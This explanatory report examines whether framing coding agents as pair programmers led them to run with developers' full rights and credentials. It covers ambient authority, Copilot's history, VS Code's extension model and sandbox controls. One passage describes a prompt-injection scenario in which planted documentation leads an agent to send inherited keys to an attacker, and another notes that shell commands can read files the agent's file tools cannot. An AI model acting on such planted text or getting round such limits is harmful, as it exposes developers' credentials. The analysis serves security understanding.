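# The pair-programmer framing of coding agents as extensions of their user

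## What does it mean for a coding agent to act as its user?

A coding agent is a large language model joined to software that lets it read and edit files, run commands and continue until a task is done. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI, GitHub Copilot CLI and the agent in the code editor Cursor. Developers often run these agents on their own computers, under their own logins. Some of the products grew out of assistants that suggested code as a person typed. Their makers sold those assistants as "copilots" or "pair programmers", after the practice of two programmers working together on one piece of code. The pair-programmer framing describes the agent in the same way, as a partner working beside a developer who stays in charge. This makes it easy to see the agent as an extension of the user, so that whatever it does counts as something the developer did.

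The word "agent" has had many definitions. The software developer Simon Willison, in *What is agentic engineering?*, has come to accept a short one, that agents "run tools in a loop to achieve a goal". Willison's *How coding agents work* explains the loop. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it a list of tools, which are functions the harness can run. If a developer asks for a fix to a failing test, the model writes the name of a tool and its inputs, such as a command that runs the tests. The harness finds that request in the text, runs the command and puts the output into the next prompt, and the model then names the next tool. Most agents have a dozen or more tools, and the most powerful of these tools run any terminal command or program the model writes.

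When an agent deletes a file, a program on the developer's machine, called the harness, deletes it because a model, often running on a company's servers, produced text instructing it to. The operating system treats the harness like any other program the developer started. Cursor's *What are coding agents?* describes a system that writes and changes software "on its own" while the user sets the goal and reviews the output, which leaves the user with less to do than a pair programmer has.

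### Accounts, credentials and ambient authority

Most operating systems decide what a program may do by checking whose account it runs under. Each file has rules about which accounts may read, change or run it, and a program normally receives all the rights of the account of the person who starts it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) attributes this to the difficulty of listing permissions for individual programs. Such a list needs stable names, and administrators can keep track of people far more easily than of programs that start and stop all day. An administrator can create a separate account for a particular program, but that takes deliberate work.

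Miller and colleagues use the term ambient authority for power that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens for anyone on its list. With no key to choose, a person can go through the wrong door as easily as the right one. Files on a Unix computer work this way. When a program asks to open a file, the system opens it if the account has permission, even if the file has nothing to do with the program's task.

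Some programs have a good reason for broad access that is unrelated to the pair-programmer framing. Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* compares two Unix commands that can both copy a file. The command cp receives two file names as plain text, and since the user might name any file, it needs the user's full rights over the file system. The command cat can make the same copy after the user's shell has opened both files and handed them over, so it needs no other access, though it gets the user's full rights anyway. A coding agent is like cp, but its needs are even harder to predict, because nobody knows at the start of a task which files the work will touch. This is a good reason to give an agent access to the project folder, but a much weaker one for letting it open the developer's mail.

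Both papers are old, and phone operating systems now confine each app, but coding agents on a developer's computer still largely fit the older pattern. The code-hosting company GitLab warns in its *Security considerations for editor extensions and CLI tools* that agents running locally have direct access to system resources, with no container to isolate them. Anthropic describes a mode of Claude Code that asks the developer before its file tools reach outside the project folder. This boundary relies on the developer's approval, so a terminal command that the developer approves can still write anywhere the developer's account can. Agents that run as add-ons to the editor VS Code have the editor's permissions, according to VS Code's *Extension runtime security*.

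The account also gives access to outside services through the credentials stored in it. A password, key or token is data that an outside service accepts as proof of who is calling, and a developer's account tends to hold many: keys that log in to servers, tokens for GitHub, passwords for databases. Some are in files, and others are in environment variables, which are named values that a program passes on to the programs it starts. Anthropic says that on Linux, Claude Code stores its own keys and tokens in a file that only the owner's account may read or write. That setting keeps out other people's accounts, but not other programs that the same person starts.

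*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) describes a constructed scenario to illustrate the pattern. An agent has a terminal, network access and several keys in its environment variables. An attacker has planted instructions in the documentation of a project the agent is analysing, which is called prompt injection. The agent follows the instructions and runs a command, which inherits the keys and sends them to the attacker in a network request. The attack doesn't depend on a software flaw in the usual sense. The agent runs in a container, but that doesn't protect the keys because they are inside it.

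Vendors offer a sandbox, in which the operating system restricts what an agent's commands can do. The commands still run with the developer's permissions, except for those the sandbox blocks. By default, Anthropic's sandbox limits where commands can write but lets them read the entire computer except for certain directories. Some helper programs that Claude Code starts stay outside the sandbox and, in Anthropic's words, "run with your full access".

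### Three meanings of "extension of the user"

People who call an agent an extension of its user may mean that it has the user's rights, that records show its actions under the user's name, or that the user is responsible for what it does. All three are often true of a coding agent on a developer's laptop, so they are easy to mistake for a single fact, but in other cases only some of them are true.

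Miller and Shapiro give the example of the card game Solitaire, which needs only a window, some mouse clicks and perhaps a file for saved games, yet on an ordinary computer runs with all of the player's authority. It could search the player's email for interesting messages and sell them on eBay without breaking any rule of the system. The program would be using the player's full rights, but the sale would be under somebody else's name, and everyone would see the player as the victim rather than hold them responsible.

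Someone can also use another person's name without having any of that person's rights. Git, the version-control system most developers use to record code changes, takes the author of a change from a text setting. Anyone can enter a colleague's name there and record a change under it without having any of the colleague's passwords. Once people discover this, the colleague is not accountable for the change.

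One party can be responsible for another's actions without lending them its name or keys. Under vicarious liability, a rule in many legal systems, a company must pay for harm that an employee causes through carelessness at work, even if the employee used their own name and keys.

Some designs for coding agents already separate the three. When Claude Code runs in Anthropic's cloud, the developer's GitHub credential never enters the machine where the agent works. That machine holds a short-lived credential for the one session, and a relay on Anthropic's side attaches the real one to traffic going to GitHub. The relay blocks some operations, such as deleting a branch. GitHub decides which branches the session may update based on the access the developer connected. The agent has far fewer rights than the developer, although GitHub still applies the developer's permissions to its work.

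*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) proposes changing what the outside service can see. Agents now often impersonate their users, so the service can't tell the agent from the person. Under delegation, the service would receive a token that identifies both the user who gave the authority and the agent that uses it. The agent could do just as much as before, but anyone who later read the log could see that a person had authorised the act and an agent had carried it out. Neither impersonation nor delegation settles who is accountable if the act does harm.

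### Cause, accountability and liability

That last question needs more precise terms because "responsible" can mean several things. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, follow the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in distinguishing between being a cause of something, having a role with duties, being legally liable and being morally responsible.

Causing an outcome is the least demanding notion, so it comes first. Suppose an agent, told to empty a test database, finds the password for the live one and wipes that instead. Porter and colleagues suggest that something is a cause if it was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together were enough to bring about the outcome. The agent's command meets this test, as does the developer's decision to start the agent. So does the act of the colleague who left the live password in a file, because without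 the password the remaining conditions would not have been enough. The test does not require identifying a main cause. A machine can therefore cause damage in the same sense as a person, and Porter and colleagues mark an AI system's "actions" with an asterisk to distinguish them from human ones.

Accountability means having to answer for an outcome. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) uses a widely used definition from Bovens (2007), in which an actor, meaning a person, group or organisation, must explain its conduct to a forum that can ask questions and pass judgment, with consequences for the actor. The forum might be a court or an auditor, but for a developer it is more often a team lead, who might ask why a database is empty. An agent can generate an explanation of what it did, sometimes a good one, but the team lead cannot impose a consequence that would mean to the agent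 what a reprimand means to a person.

Having to answer for an outcome is also different from deserving blame for it. According to Porter and colleagues, a person deserves blame only if they were a cause of the outcome, could have chosen otherwise, could reasonably have foreseen the result and fell short of a standard of care. The developer in the example may have to explain the loss to the whole company even if they could not reasonably have foreseen it and so do not deserve blame.

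Liability means that the law can impose a penalty or compensation. In countries such as England and the United States, people usually seek compensation through the law of negligence, where a claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of the kind the duty was meant to prevent. A client whose data the agent wiped might have such a claim, or one for breach of contract. The developer's colleagues, who lost an afternoon, probably have neither, but the developer must still answer to them. The agent cannot be liable, because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person.

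Developers who write about coding agents tend to hold themselves accountable for the work they delegate. Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, studied the writings of four prominent early adopters, including Willison, and found that each held himself fully accountable however much work he delegated. They borrow a scheme from project management in which the "responsible" party does a task and the "accountable" party answers for it. An agent could be responsible for a few tasks, but never accountable for any. The four engineers, whom the study picked partly for their reputations, cannot represent the whole profession, but they do show that someone can hand over most of the typing and keep all of the accountability.

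### The claim and the two rival views

This report examines the claim that the pair-programmer framing made it seem natural for an agent to act as the developer, moved responsibility for the results onto the human, and hid the agent's role as a separate actor. On the tool view, a coding agent is like any other program a developer runs, and the developer should answer for what it does. On the separate-actor view, the agent should have its own name, rights and record, even while it works for a developer.

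The two views disagree less about liability than their names suggest. Giving an agent its own name does not make it a legal person, and Porter and colleagues reject any talk of transferring moral duties to a machine, partly because people and companies can use it to escape their own duties. Someone who holds the tool view can cite this as support. But the same paper also describes the "liability sink", in which the nearest human bears the legal consequences of a failure because that person is the easiest to sue, while those who designed and deployed the system escape them. Insisting that the developer did everything the agent did could produce that result.

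People disagree more sharply about what systems and co-workers should be able to see, and whose rights the agent should use. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of security research, lists three levels at which a system can set identity: the human user, the individual agent, or a single task, with an identity that ends when the task does. According to the survey, it is still an open question whether an agent's actions belong to the operator, the agent or the task, and the answer often varies by domain.

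## Where did the pair-programmer framing come from, and does it fit an agent?

In pair programming, two programmers usually share one computer. The driver types, and the navigator directs the work and reviews the code as it appears. The technology news site VentureBeat wrote in 2021 that the partners take turns writing and reviewing.

Welter, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *From Developer Pairs to AI Copilots*, cite a meta-analysis of 15 pair programming studies by Dybå and colleagues. Pairs finished sooner and wrote better software than people working alone, but they used more working hours in total, and the benefit shrank with more experienced programmers and more complex tasks. Bird, Ford and colleagues, in *Taking Flight with Copilot*, add that teams have found pair programming hard to adopt widely because two programmers have to work at the same time. A program that could replace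 the second programmer would remove the need for both the extra hours and the shared schedule, which made the comparison attractive to a company selling one.

When two programmers share a machine and the second takes over the keyboard, the second programmer's commands run in the first one's session, with the first one's permissions. The operating system treats both people as the same user. This rarely causes trouble, because the account's owner is watching and the team knows that two people did the work. Pair programming therefore already involves acting under a colleague's login, but only while that colleague is present.

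### How GitHub presented Copilot

GitHub (2021) introduced Copilot on 29 June 2021 as "a new AI pair programmer that helps you write better code". The preview worked inside the developer's editor and suggested whole lines or functions as the developer typed. It showed each suggestion in grey and added it to the file only if the developer accepted it. VentureBeat reported that Copilot "is not designed to write code on behalf of the developer".

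GitHub's product page for the Copilot preview, *Your AI pair programmer*, told developers "You're the pilot" and promised that they were "always in charge". They could flip through alternative suggestions and reject or edit them. The page also said that Copilot did not test its own code and that using its suggestions was "at your own risk". In GitHub's trial on Python functions with their bodies removed, the model filled in the right code 43 percent of the time on the first try and 57 percent with ten tries.

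With Copilot, it made sense for the developer to both be in charge and bear the risk, because its suggestions entered the project only when the developer pressed a key to accept them. Developers could still accept a bad line in haste, but they always had the chance to read it first.

When Copilot went on general sale in June 2022, GitHub announced "Your AI pair programmer is here" and said that more than 1.2 million developers had used the preview. The company had "specifically designed GitHub Copilot as an editor extension" so that nothing would get in the developer's way. The post also called Copilot a new tool and compared it to the rise of compilers, which translate source code into something a computer can run. People don't usually think of a compiler as a partner, so GitHub's own launch post also gives some support to the tool view.

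GitHub said that Copilot was writing nearly 40 percent of the code in popular languages such as Python, in files where developers had switched it on. Bird and colleagues, from Microsoft and GitHub, described the developer as the navigator and Copilot as the one writing. But if Copilot wrote 40 percent, the developer was still typing most of the code and reviewing the rest, and so was both writing and navigating.

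### Why "Copilot"?

Rodriguez (2023), in *The AI Evolution*, a talk he gave as GitHub's vice-president of product, traced the idea to an internal paper from August 2020. He gave its title as "An Automated AI Programmer: Fact or Fiction?", but his slide had the word "pair" before "programmer". The word matters because a pair programmer joins someone whom an automated programmer would replace, but it is unclear from the talk which wording came first.

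The team first tried the product in pull requests, which are proposals to add finished changes to a project, and it did badly there. It succeeded as grey text in the editor, which Rodriguez credits to the placement and speed of the suggestions, a better model and careful prompting. The pair-programmer framing thus owes something to the abilities of the models of 2021, which were good enough to finish a line that somebody was already writing.

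In Sequoia Capital's 2024 podcast interview *GitHub CEO Thomas Dohmke on Building Copilot*, Dohmke said that a developer called Alex proposed the name "Copilot". It appealed to Nat Friedman, who ran GitHub at the time and flies planes as a hobby. Dohmke called the name "a stroke of genius" and gave no reason for it that involved control or responsibility, though he was speaking about three years after the launch, and companies do not always give every reason for a name. If the name moved responsibility onto users, that may well have been an accident.

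On an aeroplane, the copilot is a qualified pilot who can take the controls and must speak up when the captain makes a mistake. GitHub Copilot could do neither in 2021. Researchers have since used the word to mean something closer to "assistant". *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) uses "copilots" for tools that "assist the developer but are not in command".

### How a human partner differs

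A human pair programmer has their own account, even if they briefly borrow a colleague's. Copilot in 2021 had little need for one because it only suggested text. A coding agent changes files and runs commands, so it matters whose account it uses.

A partner also remembers earlier work. VentureBeat wrote at the launch that Copilot learned over time as a developer wrote more code. Bird and colleagues found that users were often confused about this. The model learned during a general training phase, and it did not use code from one developer's session to make suggestions to others. The preview also cut off files longer than a few hundred lines. Agents do better with context because they can open the project's files themselves, and Chen and colleagues think this meant participants in their study had to explain less.

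Human navigators provide much of their value by objecting and explaining. Ma and colleagues compared human and AI partners in 2023 and found mixed results. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) summarizes the study as finding that human pairs were better at sharing knowledge and AI partners were better at generating code.

Welter and colleagues randomly divided 19 students into six pairs without AI and seven individuals with Copilot, and gave everyone 45 minutes to fill in missing functions in a password manager of about 400 lines. The individuals thought aloud. The researchers counted the episodes in which somebody tried to close a gap in their knowledge. Pairs averaged 35 episodes a session, and Copilot users averaged 18.

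That difference is partly due to the set-up, because two people in conversation will say more than one person talking to a screen, and this version of Copilot had no chat window for quick questions. A more informative difference is that Copilot users ended episodes by accepting a contribution without fully understanding it more than twice as often as people in pairs did. The researchers illustrate this with the remark "If Copilot says so, it'll be right."

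Copilot had advantages too. It reminded people of details they might have missed, such as saving a change to the database. Human pairs went off topic in an eighth of their episodes, but people working with Copilot almost never did.

Welter and colleagues describe an experiment by Kuttal and colleagues in which an on-screen agent with a simulated face asked programmers questions and offered ideas. The programmers trusted the agent and accepted it as a partner, although it struggled to explain its logic or contribute ideas of its own.

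A human partner can also be held accountable for mistakes, and this affects how carefully both people work. In *Human-Human-AI Triadic Programming*, Daryanto, Wilhelm and colleagues (2026) had 20 computer science students solve problems alone with an AI assistant, with a human partner while each had a private assistant, and with a human partner and one assistant visible to both. After each task, the students rated how responsible they felt for understanding the AI's suggestions before using them. On a seven-point scale, the average was 2.80 when working alone, 2.60 with a partner and private assistants, and 6.05 with a partner and a shared assistant.

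So having a partner raised this sense of responsibility only when the partner could see what the student asked the AI to do. One student admitted not wanting to be "looked down upon" for relying on it. AI-written code made up 23.1 percent of the code students handed in when they worked alone with the AI, and under 2 percent in both conditions with a partner. The first figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 4.4 to 66.5 percent, and one pair still took 56 percent of its code from the AI. The number of sub-tasks students completed did not differ significantly between conditions.

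These were short exercises with students, and the assistant mostly gave hints according to preset rules, so the study provides little direct evidence about agents. But it identifies something a developer loses when a program replaces a human partner. A colleague can think less of a developer for accepting code they haven't read, which gives the developer a reason to read it. The pair-programmer framing puts the developer in charge but leaves them no partner to answer to while they work.

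### Assistants compared with agents

Chen and colleagues ran what they describe as the first controlled study of developers using a coding agent. In April and May 2025, they gave 20 students tasks such as fixing bugs in real projects and analysing data from the web. Each student spent 40 minutes with GitHub Copilot, which they already used regularly, and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. None had used a coding agent before. Students completed 25 percent of the tasks correctly with Copilot and 60 percent with the agent.

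The agent also took over much of the work between the first draft and the finished task. With Copilot, students installed the software they needed and ran the code themselves. The agent installed the software with hardly any instructions, and students tended to ask it to run the code and show them what it had changed. Among students who solved a task, the average time they spent on it fell from 25.1 minutes with Copilot to 12.5 with the agent. The agent worked for about 15 more minutes without instructions from the student, which brought the total to 27.9 minutes, and one student complained of just sitting there.

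The agent in this study ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, which newer models have surpassed, so its success rates are out of date. The division of work is a better guide to current products, since agents now do even more by themselves.

This division fits the driver and navigator roles poorly. The agent does the driver's job quickly, but it and the user never swap roles. The user doesn't follow each line as it appears, as a navigator in a human pair would, and often looks only once the agent has stopped. One student had to ask the agent whether it had deleted most of the functions in a file, and another was surprised that it had created ten files.

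Users may understand an agent's output less well as a result. In Chen and colleagues' survey, 55 percent of the students said they understood Copilot's output better than the agent's, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) likewise reports that coding agents improve productivity but harm understanding. The students in the 2025 study generally rated the agent as more competent than a human programmer, but most would have preferred to keep using Copilot.

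Chen and colleagues suggest that working with a copilot resembles pair programming, while working with an agent is more like working with a fellow engineer. They also describe the developer's new role as managerial. These descriptions differ slightly, since engineers do not usually have to check everything a colleague does, and managers do not share their own logins with the engineers they manage.

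### From "pair programmer" to "teammate"

In March 2023 GitHub's product page still called Copilot "Your AI pair programmer" and advised developers, "Don't fly solo". By 2025 the company wanted a new term. In *AI peer programmer*, Dohmke, writing as ashtom (2025), recalled that "AI pair programmer" had signaled what to expect from the first version. He wrote that pairing works when two developers agree on how to share "the one machine, one editor, one task". Now that models could use a terminal and a browser, he saw Copilot as on its way to becoming a "peer programmer" and a member of the team.

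Dohmke listed four expectations that he said apply to any member of a development team: agents should be predictable, steerable, tolerable and verifiable. By "tolerable" he meant that a wrong suggestion should cause the user little trouble and be easy to ignore. Few people would describe a colleague that way. Although the post described a teammate, these are standards for a tool. They are sensible requirements for a product, and a good compiler would meet most of them, but they don't include a name, permissions of the agent's own or anyone who answers for its mistakes.

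Microsoft, which owns GitHub, announced a coding agent for Copilot at its developer conference in May 2025. Microsoft's *Agentic DevOps* said the agent would take Copilot "from a pair programmer to peer" and called it "your newest teammate", but still placed the developer "at the helm", approving what the agents recommended. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter that reported from the conference, contrasted Microsoft's "peer programmer" with the many startups building replacements for software engineers.

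"Pair programmer", "agent", "teammate" and "coworker" imply different things about who acts. In GitHub's original use of "pair programmer", the developer acted and the program made suggestions. An agent, in the everyday sense, acts for somebody else, so its actions can be seen as that person's. A teammate or coworker acts in their own right. They have their own login, their colleagues can see what they did, and when they break something the team asks them about it first. Taken literally, then, the newer words favour the separate-actor view.

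The new word did come with some new controls. Microsoft described audit logs for the coding agent and protections on branches, which are separate lines of work within a project, so that a person would review every change before it shipped. A company might reasonably want the same arrangements for a new employee. But in the same post Microsoft also announced agent mode, which works inside the developer's editor and can edit many files, run tests and suggest terminal commands after a single prompt. The post mentions no comparable controls for agent mode. Yet agent mode works on the developer's machine, as the pair programmer did, and the step from suggesting code to running commands happened there too.

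So a product's rights depended more on where it ran than on what its maker called it. The wording may still have affected how people saw those rights, because GitHub had already taught developers to expect a helper inside their editor that worked under their direction. GitHub carried that expectation over to its newer products by selling code completion, agent mode and the coding agent under the name "Copilot". But a developer accepts each code completion as it comes, and reads the coding agent's proposal after the agent has finished the work.

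## How did coding agents come to hold the developer's rights?

GitHub built the first Copilot as an editor extension, a program that adds a feature to an editor. It only suggested text, but it ran with the rights of the developer's account because editors gave those rights to every extension. Later products began to use rights that the first Copilot had but didn't need.

### How editors run extensions

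VS Code runs as several separate processes, so one can fail without stopping the others. One process displays each window, and another, the extension host, runs that window's extensions. *Our Approach to Extensibility*, an early page of the VS Code documentation, gives stability as the main reason for this design. If an extension hangs, the developer can still open, type in and save files, and in this sense "the end-user is always in control of VS Code".

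The separate process protects the editor, but not the developer's files, from a bad extension. The extension host runs on Node.js, software that lets JavaScript programs read and write files, open network connections and start other programs. Because extensions have the editor's permissions, they can also change a project's settings, according to VS Code's documentation. The security company Koi complains in *A Letter to Microsoft* that even a theme, which should only change the editor's colours, may run code and read files without asking.

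Edirimannage, Elvitigala and colleagues (2024), in *Developers Are Victims Too*, analysed 52,880 VS Code extensions and found suspicious behaviour in 5.6 percent of them. These extensions could leak information or tamper with the developer's environment, but most of them may not be attacks. The study contrasts VS Code with Android and Chrome, where an app or extension needs the user's explicit permission for certain functions and data. Developers aren't given these choices when they install a VS Code extension.

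JetBrains, which makes IntelliJ IDEA and other editors, calls its extensions plugins. According to its *Understanding plugin security*, they run as part of the editor, with no sandbox or fine-grained permissions, and can read, change or delete any file the user can. A reply on the company's developer forum, in *Understanding plug-in interactions/security*, adds that all plugins run in the same Java process. JetBrains' *Class Loaders* explains that each plugin's code is loaded separately so that two plugins can use different versions of the same library. This separation doesn't limit which files they can open.

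JetBrains editors load extensions into their own process, while VS Code runs them in a separate one. This affects how much trouble a faulty extension can cause the editor, but on a developer's laptop the extension has the developer's rights either way. According to a post in *Security flaws in VS Code*, a thread on the Julia programming language forum, the older editors Vim, Neovim and Emacs have no permission model for extensions either.

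An extension's rights depend more on where it runs. When VS Code runs in a web browser, the browser's sandbox confines extensions and much of Node.js is missing, according to VS Code's *Web Extensions*. If the project is on a remote machine or in a container, VS Code's *Extension Host* describes a second host that runs there, whose extensions work with the remote machine's files.

### From a grey suggestion to the developer's shell

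To show its grey suggestions in 2021, Copilot used the developer's rights to read files and use the network, since it sent text from the developer's file to a model on a server. Developers accepted each suggestion, saved the file, installed packages, ran the program, read the errors and committed the change to Git themselves. The extension host also allowed Copilot to start programs, but the product had no feature that did so.

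The next kind of assistant takes requests in a chat window and applies its answers to the project's files. It gains the power to change several files at once, including some the developer hasn't opened. Developers still run the code themselves and paste any errors back into the chat. Makers continue to sell this kind of assistant alongside newer ones. GitLab's *Editor extensions* lists a chat for the Eclipse editor available only without agent features, and a terminal chat available only with them.

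The developer's review also moved later, because an agent in VS Code may save its edits before the developer reviews them, according to VS Code's security guide.

An agent that can run terminal commands takes over the work between edits, from installing packages to reading errors, while the developer sets the goal, answers some approval prompts and looks at the result. Letting an agent start other programs is a much larger step than letting it write files. GitLab confines its agents' file tools to the project's Git repository and keeps them away from files on the project's ignore list, which often includes files containing passwords. The agents' shell commands have neither limit, so an agent that can't open a password file with its file tool can print it with a one-line command.

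VS Code's releases of March and early April 2026 then added a preview of Autopilot, in which agents approve their own actions, retry after errors and continue until the task is complete, leaving the developer even less to do (GitHub, 2026).

Some agents run in a terminal instead of an editor. The developer types the agent's name, and the shell, the program that reads typed commands, starts it like any other program. On Unix systems, a program started this way runs under the developer's account and inherits the current folder and the shell's environment variables without any configuration. The developer chooses only the folder and the shell, usually without thinking of the shell as a choice. If the developer earlier loaded a cloud provider's key into that shell, the agent has the key too.

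GitLab states that its agents can see every environment variable in the shell session except three, which hold tokens for GitLab's own services. Withholding these is sensible and shows that a maker can keep variables from an agent, but keys for databases and cloud accounts still reach it. A maker can't easily list all of those keys, because developers name the variables as they like. GitLab also has a "headless" mode that approves every action automatically, and it recommends running this mode in a container.

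Each new feature used more of the rights that the developer's account already had, and none beyond them, so no administrator had to approve the change. VS Code had no list of permissions that an extension would have to expand when it added features, and Koi points out that extensions update silently by default. A developer could therefore install an assistant to finish lines of code and later receive a version that runs commands, without making any new decision about its rights.

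In August 2026, VS Code moved agents into their own process, called the Agent Host. *Introducing the Agent Host for persistent, portable agent sessions* (Lourens, Peet and Murtaugh, 2026) explains that each window's extension host previously ran its own agents, which stopped when the window closed. The Agent Host keeps working after the developer closes the folder, and the developer can follow the same session from another window or a browser. VS Code itself has to stay open for a session on the developer's own computer.

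Under VS Code's *Agent Host architecture*, agents run in a new process that has no separate account of its own. Their edits and commands use whatever environment contains the host, which is normally the developer's account on a laptop, or the container if the host runs in one. Older sessions, and new ones that use the editor's original agent software, still run in the extension host. Microsoft plans to remove the original agent software in February 2027.

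### What VS Code lets developers restrict

VS Code now has several controls for agents, and its documentation describes their limits. The table draws on the security guide and VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*. MCP servers, in the first row, are helper programs that give an agent extra tools.

| Control | What it does | Stated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace Trust | Disables agents in a project folder until the developer trusts it | MCP servers configured in the folder can then start without another question |
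| Permission level | Sets whether the developer, a second model or nobody checks the agent's actions | Even the manual level does not ask about every action, and the second model can make mistakes |
| Terminal rules | Set which commands run without a prompt | "Not a security boundary"; a rule against a command makes VS Code ask first but does not block it |
| Sensitive-file approval | Asks before supported edits to chosen files | Does not stop the agent reading them, or a command changing them |
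| Separate worktree | Gives a session its own working copy of the code | Does not limit access to the machine or to outside services |
| Sandbox | Has the operating system limit the files and network that terminal commands can use | Leaves out the built-in file tools, and allows outgoing network traffic unless the developer restricts it |

Some of the controls interact in ways a developer might not expect. Sessions in a separate worktree always run at the "Allow all" level, which requires no confirmation, although the worktree protects only the code. In Copilot sessions, the agent software can approve read-only or sandboxed commands before it checks the developer's terminal rules, so a command can run without a prompt even when a rule requires one.

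The controls also depend on which agent the developer chooses. VS Code can run Anthropic's Claude agent and OpenAI's Codex as well as Copilot. Codex asks by default before it uses the internet or anything outside the project folder. Neither Claude nor Codex can enforce the restrictions that companies set for Copilot, so VS Code disables both agents where such restrictions apply, unless an administrator allows them.

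Only the sandbox reduces what a command can do once it is running. VS Code's *Understand trust and safety for AI agents* states that the sandbox is not "a virtual machine or user-account boundary". The sandbox can block a command from reading the folder that holds the developer's server keys, but it doesn't protect credentials the developer passes in explicitly. The folders and caches of the developer's tools can also widen what a command reaches.

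Other makers restrict the same things. Zed sandboxes the terminal commands and web requests of its code editor's built-in agent, but not the editor itself, its extensions, other companies' agents or the developer's normal terminals. Anthropic's sandbox for Claude Code covers shell commands but not the file tools, and on Windows it works only inside the Linux subsystem. Shell commands are a sensible place to start because they can launch any program. Zed already had rules about which commands to allow, but it argues that rules can't achieve the same restrictions as a sandbox.

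Makers also use sandboxes to reduce how often an agent must ask for approval. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* presents the sandbox as a way to let Claude run most commands without stopping to ask. The developer sets limits once, and the agent loses some rights but can use the others with less supervision.

### Did the framing set the default?

The agent's rights came mainly from a technical convention that is older than the pair-programmer framing. Ordinary programs run with the full rights of whoever starts them. VS Code extensions follow the same pattern, and people objected to it before Copilot existed. Koi cites a 2018 GitHub request for a permission model for VS Code extensions, which was still open when Koi wrote. Koi has an interest in the matter because it offers a tool that checks extensions for risks, but the request came three years before GitHub called anything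 an AI pair programmer.

VS Code's engineers also had a chance to reduce extensions' rights, but left those rights unchanged for reasons unrelated to AI partners. In *Migrating VS Code to Process Sandboxing*, Pasero (2022) describes how the team sandboxed the editor's windows, a project that began in early 2020 and was due to finish in early 2023. Because attackers had been able to run Node.js code from inside a window, the team removed Node.js from the windows and had them request files by messaging another process.

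The extension host had been a child process of the window, so it had to move. The team wanted to run it in a process that kept full Node.js support, could start other programs, and preserved most of the existing behaviour. Electron, the framework VS Code is built on, had no such process type, so the team contributed one. This work preserved the rights that agents would later use. Copilot's preview came out midway through the project, but the requirements applied to every extension, and Pasero does not discuss Copilot.

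This evidence counts against a strong version of the claim, that nobody noticed the default because the agent seemed to be a partner. The engineers thought carefully about which rights each process should have. They restricted the windows, whose code they could rewrite themselves, but not the extensions, because new limits would have broken code written by thousands of other people.

JetBrains plugins support the same conclusion. They use a different architecture and come from a different company, yet they have the same rights. So do themes and code formatters, which nobody presents as partners. A VS Code extension loses many of those rights when it runs in a browser, whatever its maker calls it. Claude Code's cloud sessions, described earlier, have no developer's login to inherit, and Anthropic designed a limited credential for them instead.

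There are also practical reasons to run a coding agent under the developer's account. The agent needs compilers, package managers and test tools, which the developer has usually installed and configured there already. A separate account would need its own access to all of these, and the developer would need access to the files the agent created. These needs would exist even if GitHub had not called Copilot a pair programmer.

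Edirimannage and colleagues think Microsoft probably left extensions unrestricted to encourage a large market of them, which would help VS Code gain users. They present this as a guess and cite no internal documents. If they are right, this commercial motive would explain why the rule survived years of complaints. But the motive concerns extensions in general and would have applied without Copilot.

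Convention explains how the default began better than why it survived once agents arrived. With a conventional extension, trusting the publisher is a reasonable substitute for checking permissions, because the extension does what its publisher programmed. An agent decides what to do partly from text it reads while working, including text written by strangers. VS Code 1.97 added a prompt about whether to trust an extension's publisher, but the prompt doesn't address this problem. It also treats the publishers of already installed extensions as trusted.

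Some critics of the extension model didn't foresee this problem either. Edirimannage and colleagues considered extensions that are malicious, have security holes or collect too much data. An assistant that isn't malicious but follows an instruction planted in a web page fits none of these categories neatly, although it is closest to an extension with a security hole. The omission is understandable because they collected their extensions between July and October 2023, before agents that run commands were common in editors.

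The timing of VS Code's restrictions fits the idea that the framing made the default easier to leave alone. Microsoft was offering agent mode to VS Code users by spring 2025, but VS Code's sandbox for terminal commands was still experimental and limited to macOS and Linux in the January 2026 release (GitHub, 2026). GitHub put local sandboxes for Copilot's shell commands into public preview in June (GitHub, 2026), and according to its *Using local sandboxing*, developers still have to turn them on themselves. Autopilot reached preview before then. Microsoft therefore let developers stop supervising each action before it had a finished way to limit what those actions could reach.

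But the same delay could have had other causes. The sandbox for VS Code's windows took about three years, so a preview within a year or so of agent mode isn't slow by the team's own standards. Competition with other makers would also explain why features came first. The post on the Julia forum goes further and calls it "practically impossible" to add permissions to a system that began without them. This seems too strong, since the VS Code team did sandbox its windows, but Edirimannage and colleagues also think fixing the extension model would take a complete redesign.

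The documentation's wording shows the framing more directly. VS Code's page on trust and safety has a section headed "Stay in control", which recalls GitHub's 2021 promise that developers were "always in charge". The page warns that an agent with network access can take actions "on your behalf" that are hard to reverse, such as pushing code or triggering a financial transaction. The phrase attributes these actions to the developer's authority, even if the developer never wanted them. However, the phrase is common in computing, and programmers also use it for mail servers and web browsers. The page also states openly that the sandbox is not an account boundary, so a careful reader can find out whose rights the agent has.

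Neither Pasero nor Lourens and colleagues discuss whether extensions or agents should run under an account other than the developer's. This omission doesn't help in choosing between the two explanations, because both would account for it. If the framing had made the arrangement seem natural, nobody would have thought to raise the question, and if the engineers were simply following the ordinary rule for programs, they would have had no need to.

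Microsoft's internal design discussions might show what its engineers had in mind. To test the framing's effect on users, researchers could give developers the same coding agent, describe it to half of them as a pair programmer and to the other half as a third-party program that runs commands, then ask each developer which folders, keys and accounts it should have. If the first group granted more access, the framing could help keep the default in place, even though it did not create it.

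## What do commits, logs and credentials show about who acted?

When an agent works with a developer's access rights, its actions are usually recorded under the developer's name. Most systems record an account or a key, but have no field for the program that used it. This matters most when something goes wrong and a colleague or auditor who never saw the developer's screen has to work out what happened.

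### One push, traced through five records

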